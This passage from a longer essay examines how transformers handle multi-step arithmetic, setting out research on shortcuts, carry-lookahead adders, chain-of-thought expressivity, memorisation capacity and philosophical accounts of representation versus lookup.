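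Larger models from 2024 had a similar weakness when they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from nearly 100% to about 30% accuracy on three-step problems when two of the steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems that subtracted no variables. This fits the shortcut explanation, especially since subtracting variables had little effect on the network that worked step by step. But the researchers didn't look inside the larger models, so we can't be sure they used the same shortcut.

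Small transformers can learn to keep track of variables when the chain is short. In *Assign and Add* (2026), Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, with the variables in no fixed order. They left about 30% of number pairs out of training in every form, so leaving out 1 + 3 also meant leaving out c + 3 with c = 1. The network got 99.4% of these unseen cases right.

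The network first learned to add plain numbers in its MLP layer. Its attention heads then learned to fetch the value of each variable and deliver it to the same layer. Exoo and colleagues found that this depended on varied training data, which had to include about a quarter of all possible pairs and at least one problem with two variables for every five with plain numbers. These problems require only one lookup before the addition, while each result in a five-step chain depends on the one before it. The length of the chain may therefore have caused some of the trouble with shuffled steps.

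### Steps that training doesn't find

A network might take a shortcut because it has too few layers to carry out all the steps. The next section discusses formal limits of this kind. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that these limits don't explain. A two-layer transformer trained to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer transformer did no better.

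To multiply by the method they considered, we need a running total for each column of the answer. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers. The total for column k is

tₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (the carry from column k − 1).

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and any remaining digits carry over to the next total. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is carried from the 10. The answer is 408.

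The middle columns are the hardest because they involve the most products and a carry that depends on every column to the right. The network quickly learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, later learned the third from the right, and never learned the four in between.

The two-layer network did learn to multiply when the researchers trained it differently. At first, the training examples showed the working between the question and the answer. The researchers then removed eight tokens of working after each pass through the data, until the network had to answer immediately. It got 100% of new problems right. Its first layer paired digits and stored information about their products at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each column.

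Bai and colleagues also trained a network to predict the running totals along with the answer, without showing it any working, and it reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough to carry out the steps, but the network didn't learn to do so through ordinary training, even with ten more layers. Larger networks may still do better, since the paper mentions a model with two billion parameters that reached 95%.

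*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is difficult for networks because the digits are written in a single line. It disputes the explanation that the difficulty comes from having to combine digits that are far apart in the text. If we arrange the products of all the pairs of digits in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. However, the grid, like the running totals, supplies part of the method in advance, because the network no longer has to work out which digits to combine.

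### Tokens, optimisers and luck

The way a model divides numbers into tokens can affect what it learns. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with a single token for each number from 0 to 999. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the networks had to add them in blocks. In the other, every number and every sum fit into one token.

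A network that adds in blocks has to deal with remainders. If two blocks are 700 and 600, for example, it has to write 300 and carry the 1. The networks that added in blocks all learned representations from which a simple probe could read a number's last digit and whether it was even, the kind of information the circle method uses. When every sum fit into one token, the network never had to carry, and the probes did little better than chance.

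The single-token results also depended on luck and on the *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Of two networks trained with the optimiser AdamW, one grokked and the other never learned to solve new problems, although they differed only in their random starting points. The researchers ran each combination just twice, so we can't tell how common either outcome is.

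These findings are about how networks represent numbers, so they are only indirect evidence of whether networks chain steps. Fu and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from periodic patterns. An LSTM, an older type of network, trained on ordinary text had even stronger patterns of period 10 than a transformer did, but a probe couldn't read the last digit from them. Even a count of how often each number appears in the text has these patterns.

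### Does grokking happen in language models?

We don't yet know whether a language model will eventually replace its heuristics with a general rule if it trains for long enough, as grokking might lead us to expect. So far, the evidence from ordinary language training points to gradual change. Pythia's arithmetic rules developed bit by bit, and Fu and colleagues found that number features grew smoothly in a transformer trained on web text. But neither result settles the question, because Pythia never became good at arithmetic, and the smooth growth was in the transformer's representations rather than its answers.

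The difference may come from the data. Networks that grok usually see a small set of examples many times, about 1,000 in the single-token addition task. Web text is much more varied, and the experiments with invented facts showed that enough variety of the right kind can remove the delay between memorising and generalising. A language model could therefore learn general methods gradually, alongside the answers it memorises, without any visible jump. None of these studies tested this conjecture in a language model.

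The same caution applies to the other factors. In the small networks, researchers changed the order of the steps or the mix of examples and kept most other things the same, so we can be fairly confident that these changes made the difference. In a language model's training data, many factors vary at once. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes earlier findings that models struggle to combine two facts that came from different paragraphs of the training text. Claude may have learned the route through Texas partly because many texts mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together. But those texts would also strengthen the direct link between Dallas and Austin, so they could encourage both the chain and the shortcut.

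## Does computing in parallel mean having no intermediate steps?

A network can work out an answer instead of relying on shortcuts, even if it doesn't go through the problem in sequence. The circles that Llama uses for addition operate in parallel, and together they produce a sum that later layers use.

Arguments about bags of heuristics often confuse three questions about a procedure: whether its parts work in parallel or in sequence, whether it uses many rules or one, and whether we can describe its cases briefly or have to list them. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. To brighten a photograph, a computer can apply one rule to every pixel at the same time, while a tax form has many rules that we apply in order. A phone book needs only one rule (find the name and read the number), but no short description would produce all the numbers. The rule machine in the opening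 section has 500 rules, but a few sentences were enough to describe them. Directions to a friend's house are sequential, but they are just a list of turns. Some circuits add numbers in parallel by a method that is general, brief and exact.

### Computing all the carries at once

The schoolbook method adds 348 and 256 from right to left, because each column may have to wait for a carry from the column to its right. A *carry-lookahead adder* is a circuit that avoids this wait. It first adds the digits in each column separately. If a column's digits add up to 10 or more, the column *generates* a carry, which it sends left whether or not it receives one. If they add up to exactly 9, the column *passes on* a carry, sending one left only if it receives one.

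| Column | Digits | Total | Generates a carry | Passes on a carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (0) | 8 and 6 | 14 | Yes | No |
| Tens (1) | 4 and 5 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Hundreds (2) | 3 and 2 | 5 | No | No |

Write gᵢ for "column i generates a carry", pᵢ for "column i passes on a carry" and cᵢ for the carry that enters column i. Then

cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ or (pᵢ and cᵢ)

This still looks sequential, since each carry depends on the one before. But we can replace cᵢ with its own formula, and repeat this until no carries are left on the right-hand side. Nothing enters the units column, so c₀ is 0 and drops out:

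c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ or (p₁ and g₀)

c₃ = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

The circuit can now compute all three carries at the same time. The carry into the tens is 1 because the units generate one. The carry into the hundreds is 1 because the tens pass that carry on. The carry out of the hundreds is 0 because the hundreds neither generate a carry nor pass one on. Each column then adds its incoming carry and keeps the last digit. The units give 4 (from 14), the tens give 0 (from 9 + 1), and the hundreds give 6 (from 5 + 1), so the answer is 604.

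In *Notes on Complexity Theory*, Katz (2011) proves that the binary version of this circuit needs the same number of layers however long the numbers are, if each gate can take any number of inputs. A circuit for the schoolbook method gets deeper with every extra digit. Modern hardware uses variants of the parallel design.

The parallel adder has intermediate steps. It computes the carry into the hundreds from facts about the units and the tens, then uses it to get the 6, so this carry is a composed intermediate state. Unlike the schoolbook adder, the parallel adder doesn't compute any carry from another carry, and an intervention can show this. Suppose we set the carry into the tens to 0. The schoolbook adder gets 9 in the tens, carries nothing into the hundreds and prints 594. The parallel adder also gets 9 in the tens, but its carry into the hundreds is still 1 because it was computed separately,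 so it prints 694.

Someone who examined this circuit one gate at a time might not recognise it as an adder. One gate is active when the units digits add up to at least 10 and the tens digits add up to exactly 9, as in 348 + 256, 117 + 285 and 909 + 192. Whenever it is active, the answer has a 0 in the tens place. This fits the definition of a heuristic. Other gates respond to other combinations of columns, and none of them carries out addition. A list of the gates would look like a bag of unrelated local checks, but the circuit as a whole always adds correctly.

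### When is a list of rules a single method?

Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, has a criterion for when a collection of circuits counts as one method. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size. The adder above can't take four-digit numbers, so adding numbers of any length requires a *family* of circuits, one for each length. If the circuits in a family can differ arbitrarily, the family can compute things that no program can.

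*Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation* (Bun, 2023) gives the standard illustration. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the problem is to decide whether program n will ever stop running. No program can answer this correctly for every n. A family of circuits, with one circuit for each n, can do so because circuit n only has to output one fixed answer, and some circuit outputs the right one. Although each circuit is trivial, no program can produce them all.

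To exclude such cases, theorists require *uniformity*, meaning that a single program must be able to generate the circuit for any input length n. In the version that Katz defines, the program's working memory can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of n. The carry-lookahead adder easily meets this requirement. For each column, the program adds one gate for every column to the right. Each gate is active when its corresponding right-hand column generates a carry and all the columns in between pass it on.

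A commenter on the Othello-GPT report suggested applying this idea to heuristics. If a short rule could generate the model's whole list of heuristics, the list might be an algorithm carried out in parallel.

The suggestion works well for one part of the task. A short rule generates all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal: choose a square, a direction and a number of opposing discs, and keep the pattern if the line fits on the board. It is less clear whether a short rule could generate the heuristics that determine who owns each disc. The researchers traced only one of these in detail, for the line from A4 to D4. To test the suggestion, someone could move and rotate that heuristic to other parts of the board and look for neurons that implement the copies. If each region had its own rules and exceptions, we would have to list them.

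A short generating rule isn't enough to rule out a lookup table, though, since "Write a + b in row a, column b" generates the entire addition table. The table fails because it grows far too quickly. For two 20-digit numbers it needs 10^40 cells, while the formulas for the parallel adder's carries contain 210 terms. Theorists therefore usually limit circuit size as well. Othello-GPT plays on a board of one size, so there is no growth to measure, and uniformity applies to it only by analogy. The next section considers more direct ways to measure how much a network resembles a table.

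### Fewer layers than steps

Othello-GPT's limited depth is another reason for it to work in parallel. The obvious way to track the board is to update it after every move, which takes up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied when a transformer can reproduce a long series of updates with far fewer layers than steps.

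They considered *finite automata*, systems with a fixed number of possible states in which the old state and the latest input determine the new state. A lamp with a push button is a simple example. Its two states are on and off, and at each step someone either presses the button or doesn't.

We can find the lamp's final state without following it through every step. Two presses cancel out, so any pair of inputs amounts to either "switch" or "leave alone". We can simplify all the pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 100 inputs, this takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can use this method for every finite automaton, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

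Many automata need even fewer layers. A single layer can track the lamp, because attention can count the presses and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Two layers of a slightly modified transformer can track a robot that moves left or right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is and however many moves the robot makes. More generally, a fixed number of layers is enough for any *solvable* automaton, roughly one that we can build from simple memories and counters that wrap around.

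Some automata are not solvable. One has 60 states, which correspond to half of the ways to rearrange five objects. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track these rearrangements over arbitrarily many steps, unless two classes of circuit that theorists believe to be different are the same.

These results don't explain how Othello-GPT works. Combining 60 moves in pairs would take only six rounds, but the width of the network in the proof grows with the number of states. An Othello board has 64 squares that can each be black, white or empty, which gives about 10^30 arrangements. A model of practical size has to exploit the structure of the game in some other way, perhaps with local rules.

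Liu and colleagues call their solutions "shortcuts" because they use fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. Unlike the shortcuts in the previous section, these can be right for every input. The solutions networks learned in training were less reliable. The researchers trained small transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. However, training was unstable, and the researchers didn't establish which method most of the networks used.

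Accuracy fell when the sequences were longer or when button presses became more or less common. For the lamp, this was probably because the network counted the presses and relied on what it had learned about each count. A random sequence of 100 inputs rarely contains fewer than 35 or more than 65 presses, so training taught the network little about a count of 80. This supports a link between the two senses of "shortcut". The parallel method is correct in principle, but it replaces the lamp's two states with a hundred possible counts, and a network that has learned only some of them has a rule that fails on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers trained transformers to write down the state after each input and to attend mainly to recent positions, accuracy stayed perfect in these tests.

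### Why writing things down helps

Writing down the state also gets around the limit on depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately within the problem class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. TC⁰ contains both addition and multiplication, so this limit doesn't explain why the small networks failed to learn to multiply.

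A model can escape this limit with a *chain of thought*, a series of tokens that it writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the text, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer onwards. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
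|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Reproduce every finite automaton, including the rearrangements of five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

Their central proof shows that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing about t tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) add in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that longer chains always let a transformer solve more problems. For example, some problems with inputs of length n can be solved by writing about n^1.01 tokens but not by writing about n.

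These proofs concern idealised transformers with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also points out that such results describe what happens as inputs grow longer. We can't use them to work out how many steps a particular model can perform in one pass.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured this for small transformers, using the automaton with 60 states. In a single pass, a two-layer network tracked about 8 steps, a four-layer one about 30, and an eight-layer one about 110. These networks tracked far more steps than they had layers, so they must have combined many steps within each layer. Networks that wrote down the state after every step were right every time on the longest sequences tested, which had 128 steps. When the researchers replaced these written states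 with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. This drop is weaker evidence that the models needed every step, because a finished chain usually states the answer, which the filler also removes. Shuffling the sentences of the chain hardly affected accuracy, probably because the models could still find the sentence with the answer. The test does show that the models couldn't solve most of these problems again in a single pass.

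### Carries in a language model

In *The Shape of Addition* (June 2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues looked for column totals and carries inside Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. They gave it 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers, and told it to write only the answer.

Like Gemma 2 9B, the model writes one digit per forward pass, starting from the left. It therefore has to look ahead to find the carry into each column, as the parallel adder does.

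The researchers trained probes on the last layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit. The probes identified the last digit of the column's total with 98.6% accuracy and the incoming carry (0, 1 or 2) with 96.8%. Both became much easier to read at layer 24. This is consistent with the model computing the total and the carry in parallel, but the researchers didn't trace the circuit that produces them.

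The model's mistakes suggest that it estimates the carry instead of deciding it with exact yes-or-no checks. Wen and colleagues define a column's *carry potential*, Φ, by adding up the totals of the columns to its right, giving each column a tenth of the weight of the one before:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the column immediately to the right, r₂ is the total of the next one, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. For the hundreds column of 348 + 256, Φ is 9/10 + 14/100 = 1.04, so the carry is 1.

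If the model estimates Φ with a small random error, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number, which is what Wen and colleagues found. The pattern fitted a typical error of about 0.05, and 93% of the wrong digits they classified were off by one. With an error of that size, a model would get the carry wrong about 21% of the time when Φ is 1.04 and almost never when it is 1.5. The 0.05 figure comes from much longer sums, so it doesn't mean that Qwen would often get 348 + 256 wrong. The difficult columns are those that nearly produce a carry by themselves, so that the result depends on columns further to the right. The parallel adder handles these cases exactly, using its gates for passing on a carry.

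The typical error rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed a similar pattern of mistakes. A transformer trained only on addition also showed the pattern partway through training, but by the end its internal activity fell into more clearly separated groups. A rough estimate of the carry may therefore be a stage that more training can improve on.

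Wen and colleagues also tested whether the carry affects the model's answer by shifting the model's activity from its average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards its average for "digit 5, carry 2". The answer changed from 4 to 5, and a smaller shift was enough when Φ was close to a whole number. But the two averages differ in the digit as well as the carry, and the researchers intervened just before the output, so the shift may simply have favoured a different digit. There is good evidence that the model represents the carry, but the evidence that it uses the carry as a composed intermediate state is weaker than it was for the sums behind Llama's answers about months.

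The instruction to write only the answer also made the task unusually hard. The leading models of 2026 normally do long calculations by writing out the steps. A model that writes "8 + 6 = 14, carry 1" and then "4 + 5 + 1 = 10, carry 1" doesn't have to look ahead across ten columns, because the carry is in the text and each pass has only a small sum to do. The model might well do that sum with a bag of heuristics, in which case the heuristics would compute each step and the written carries would connect the steps.

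## How close is a bag of heuristics to a lookup table?

Even when a model writes out its working, it has to produce each small result, such as 8 + 6 = 14, in a single forward pass. A sceptic could say this step is just lookup, with the table spread over thousands of neurons.

We can call this view *distributed lookup*, and there is a good case for it. On the key-and-value reading of MLP neurons, each neuron stores a pattern and a response, and the model adds up the responses of the neurons whose patterns match the input. It creates no new patterns or responses while it runs. Nikankin and colleagues describe their results similarly, calling each neuron a "memorized heuristic" and placing the model's method somewhere between memorisation and a robust algorithm.

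### What a plain table lacks

In a table of sums, each pair of numbers has its own cell, but a single neuron can contribute to many sums. One neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B responds to additions whose results have a 5 in the tens place, and the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are 250 to 259. It therefore helps with thousands of sums, each of which also depends on many other neurons.

The matching is also graded. In a lookup table, a pair of numbers either selects a cell or doesn't, but a neuron can be slightly active and contribute a small amount, so several weak matches can outweigh a strong one.

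Finally, a lookup table only has answers for stored pairs, while a neuron that responds to a range of results can also respond to a new sum in that range. Nikankin and colleagues didn't show that Llama's neurons do this, because they only tested numbers from 0 to 300. Those numbers form 90,601 ordered pairs, and Llama may have seen most of these sums in training. Better evidence comes from networks whose training data researchers controlled, such as the Othello model that played well even though a quarter of the game tree was left out of its training data.

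A sceptic could accept all these differences and still say the model just has a better kind of table, so it helps to ask how large a table the neurons could hold.

### Counting neurons, weights and bits

Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. A sum of s can come from s + 1 ordered pairs (0 + s, 1 + (s − 1) and so on), so the number of pairs with a sum of at most 1,000 is

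1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,001 = 501,501.

Nikankin and colleagues needed only 3,200 neurons in the later layers for each operator. If each neuron stored one answer, the neurons would cover less than 1% of these sums.

There are far fewer neurons than sums, but a neuron can store much more than one answer. Each of these neurons has two lists of weights for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it. Each list contains 4,096 weights, so the 3,200 neurons have 3,200 × 3 × 4,096 = 39,321,600 weights, or about 78 for every sum. By this count, the neurons have plenty of room for a lookup table.

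Bits are a better unit of storage than weights, because we don't know how much information each weight holds. A number from 0 to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the table's answers take about 5 million bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how many bits a model can store per parameter (a number adjusted in training). They trained small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits it takes to encode the sequences with the model's help. As they added more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used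 for memorisation.

Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on each artificial fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a test like Morris and colleagues' to another family of small transformers and gets about 0.8.

Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the 3,200 neurons could store about 31 million bits, six times what the table needs. At 3.6 bits per weight, they could store 28 times what it needs. These per-weight estimates come from whole networks trained only to memorise, and Llama's neurons are probably used for other things as well. Still, we can't rule out a table of sums for lack of capacity.

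By contrast, Llama 3 8B can't have stored all its training text word for word, let alone the conversations in Block's machine. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, and then began to rely more on general patterns. Limited capacity doesn't force Llama to learn a general method for small sums, though, because the whole table would take up only about 0.02% of its capacity.

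### How short a description would do?

Capacity measures how much a network could store, which may be more than it does store. A fairer measure of how much a network resembles a lookup table is the length of the shortest description of its rules. A list of unrelated answers can't be shortened much, while a general method needs only a few instructions however many cases it covers.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest description that reproduces it. No program can calculate this for every object, but the length of any description that reproduces the object is an upper limit.

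We can apply the idea to the three adding machines from the opening section by counting the bits needed to write out their stored entries. The table stores 10,000 answers, each between 0 and 198, which take about 76,000 bits. The rule machine stores 100 last digits and 400 ranges, which take about 2,400 bits. The schoolbook adder stores 100 single-digit sums, which take about 425 bits. The last two also need short instructions for combining their entries.

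A short rule can generate the whole table, but it describes what the table contains, not how the machine works. A misprint in one cell affects only one sum, so a description that can also represent a damaged table has to list every cell separately. A misprint in one of the last-digit rules, by contrast, affects 100 sums.

For Llama, we could start with the labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave the neurons. By a rough count, their families contain fewer than 5,000 possible rules for addition, so 13 bits are enough to identify one. Storing one label for each of the 3,200 neurons would take about 42,000 bits, 5% of the size of a table of the sums they tested.

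Llama's method would be far from a table if the labels were enough to reproduce its answers, but 9% of the neurons have no label, the other labels allow many exceptions, and no label specifies how strongly a neuron responds. Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure how much information would fill these gaps. To find out, researchers could replace each neuron with a simple function based on its label, then add corrections until the model's accuracy recovered. If the corrections took nearly as many bits as the table, the sceptic would be largely right.

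We know more about the 28 neurons that Llama uses to add on circles. They have 344,064 weights, but six periods and a few facts about each neuron describe most of what they do. These neurons account for most of what their layer contributes to addition, so at least part of Llama's method has a short description. We can't infer from this how long a complete description would be.

### Removing memorised text

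Another approach is to remove what a model uses to recite memorised text and see whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo-2 7B, a 2024 language model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

Their method depends on the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If we change a model's weights slightly in some direction (some combination of increases and decreases), the loss may rise sharply or hardly at all. *Curvature* measures how sharply it rises. Directions that the model uses for many passages have fairly high curvature on average. A direction that it uses for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage, but its average across passages is low because the model doesn't use it for the others.

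The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the model's 32 layers, they then removed the directions with the lowest curvature from the weights that MLP neurons use to read the residual stream. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. Its performance on other tasks varied widely:

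| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, but it then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies and hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

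These results suggest that arithmetic is closer to recitation than logical reasoning is. But the edit removes directions that few inputs use, whether or not those directions store individual answers. Most text contains no sums, so even a perfect adding circuit might have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the removed directions could contain precise, sophisticated structure, such as the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

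The model's mistakes might help decide between these explanations, though one mistake about sheep isn't enough. If the edit erased entries from a table, the model should get some sums wrong but similar ones right. Damage to a circle should instead cause related errors across many sums, such as wrong last digits.

### Lookup as the default assumption

Millière and Buckner's null hypothesis is that a language model is only a version of Block's machine. They compare it to Morgan's Canon, a principle from the study of animal behaviour under which researchers try to rule out simpler explanations, such as a reflex, before crediting an animal with sophisticated thought. Millière and Buckner think language models are more than Block's machine because the models can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new text.

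The capacity estimates suggest that lookup is a sensible default explanation for how a model does small sums, but a poor one for how it holds a conversation. Ruling out pure lookup doesn't show whether the model uses a general procedure, a bag of heuristics, or a mixture of these with some lookup.

### Yetman's four conditions

In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner argue that disputes about whether models merely match shallow patterns stem from deeper disagreements about language and cognition. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman addresses the narrower question of whether models process internal representations or only memorise and look things up.

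For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** The state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** The system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** Using the information enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, so that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
- **Role:** The state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

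Yetman claims that these conditions are enough for representation, but not that all of them are necessary. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the city's streets and helps its owner get around. It also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the owner doesn't use that information.

The information condition has a precise definition. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y, the information that Y carries about X is

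I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose the last digit of a sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, which gives an uncertainty of 3.32 bits. If a neuron is active when the sum is even and inactive when it is odd, knowing whether it is active leaves five possible digits and an uncertainty of 2.32 bits. The neuron therefore carries one bit of information about the last digit.

Yetman's main argument against lookup is that a table can't deal with inputs that aren't in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman thinks lookup is implausible for the Othello model because the model succeeds in unfamiliar games.

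In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed a language model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colours, which gave each code a new name but preserved the relationships between colours. The model did about as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the names at random. This suggests it used the structure of the colour space, though not very reliably.

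Yetman says that representation is the only serious explanation left if the lookup view fails in such cases, but one of Yetman's own examples suggests another. In it, Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map, but she might also get there by taking every right turn, which requires neither a map nor a memorised list of routes.

Yetman accepts that success alone doesn't prove that a system has representations, so the argument depends on examining the system's internals. The strongest case is again Othello-GPT, where researchers could read and edit the model's internal representation of the board.

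### Can a looser kind of table escape?

A defender of lookup could say that language models retrieve answers approximately. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes them as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the last few words, using counts of how often they have appeared together. On this view, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation one word at a time rather than finding an exact stored text, as a database would.

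Yetman discusses a similar proposal by Walid Saba, that language models are *fuzzy hash tables*. An ordinary hash table uses each input to calculate which compartment, or bucket, to search. A fuzzy one puts similar inputs in the same bucket, so it can respond to inputs it hasn't stored.

Yetman illustrates this with a translator that sorts English words into buckets by their pairs of neighbouring letters. The bucket for "cat" contains *ca* and *at*, and the bucket for "kitten" contains *ki*, *it*, *tt*, *te* and *en*. The new word "kitty" shares three pairs with the "kitten" bucket and none with the "cat" bucket, so the translator correctly gives *chaton*, the French for "kitten".

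Yetman replies that the buckets are plausibly representations of features of the input, so a fuzzy hash table would be one way of using representations, not an alternative to them. The reply works, but Yetman may concede more to the sceptic than it seems, because the translator's buckets represent spelling and nothing about cats or cities. The word "city" shares *it* with the kitten bucket and nothing with the cat bucket, so the translator would also translate "city" as *chaton*.

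Yetman replies similarly to Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, arguing that compression could be how a model forms useful representations. This fits with using description length as a measure, since a model that finds general patterns needs less space than one that stores every case.

### Do the heuristics represent anything?

For Yetman, whether a heuristic counts as a representation depends on how robust the resulting behaviour is, and this depends on what we want to explain. BERT's word-overlap rule may help explain why the model does well on ordinary test questions. But if we want to know whether BERT understands language, its failures on reworded sentences matter much more.

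By this standard, many of Llama's arithmetic neurons probably represent features of the answer. Their activity carries information about the answer's size or last digit, and Du and colleagues could often change a particular digit by altering the neurons linked to it. The behaviour is also fairly robust across the sums researchers tested. But Llama may not represent the rules themselves. Yetman distinguishes between following a rule because one represents it and merely acting in line with it, as Maha might if she turned right out of habit.

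However, the four conditions also seem to apply to parts of a plain table. Suppose a pointer marks the current row in the table of sums. When it points to row 36, it carries information about the first number, which the machine uses to find the answer. If someone moves it to row 42, the answer to 36 + 59 changes from 95 to 101. Both the table and the rule machine fail for numbers above 99, so Yetman couldn't reject only the table as not robust on that basis. The important difference is that the pointer represents only one of the inputs, while the rule machine also represents partial results, such as that the sum is between 90 and 98.

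The conditions also don't require representations to affect one another. Yetman mentions "rulebound interactions" between representations when describing how cognitive scientists explain behaviour, but each condition concerns only a single state, the feature it represents and what the system does with that state. For example, the translator compares "kitty" with each bucket separately and chooses the best match, so if we delete the cat bucket, "kitty" still shares three pairs with the kitten bucket. Yetman's reply therefore gives us good reason to think that the buckets represent something, but no reason to think that they interact.

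## When do internal states count as interacting?

Meeting Yetman's conditions doesn't show that a system's states interact, and the proposal that thought requires interacting states leaves open what kind of effect would be enough. Internal states can work together in at least four ways:

- **Adding:** Each state contributes to the output separately, and the system only adds up the contributions.
- **Joint effect:** Two states together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.
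- **Relay:** A later part of the system reads a state and transforms it into something else.
- **Sharing:** Several tasks use the same state.

The rule machine from the opening section only adds. A bank vault that needs two keys shows a joint effect, since either key alone does nothing. The carry in the schoolbook adder is a relay, because the adder uses it to work out the next column. A calculator that uses one adding circuit for both totals and averages shares that circuit's result between two tasks.

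These grades run roughly from the loosest connection to the closest, but a case can meet a closer grade without meeting every looser one. For example, the two keys have a joint effect, although neither is a relay.

### A test for joint effects

Suppose we want to know whether two parts of a network, A and B, have a joint effect on its answer to 36 + 59. We run the network four times: with both parts working, with only A, with only B, and with neither. The rest of the network keeps running each time. If v is the logit of the right answer, the joint effect is

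v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

Here are two invented cases:

| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Joint effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 |

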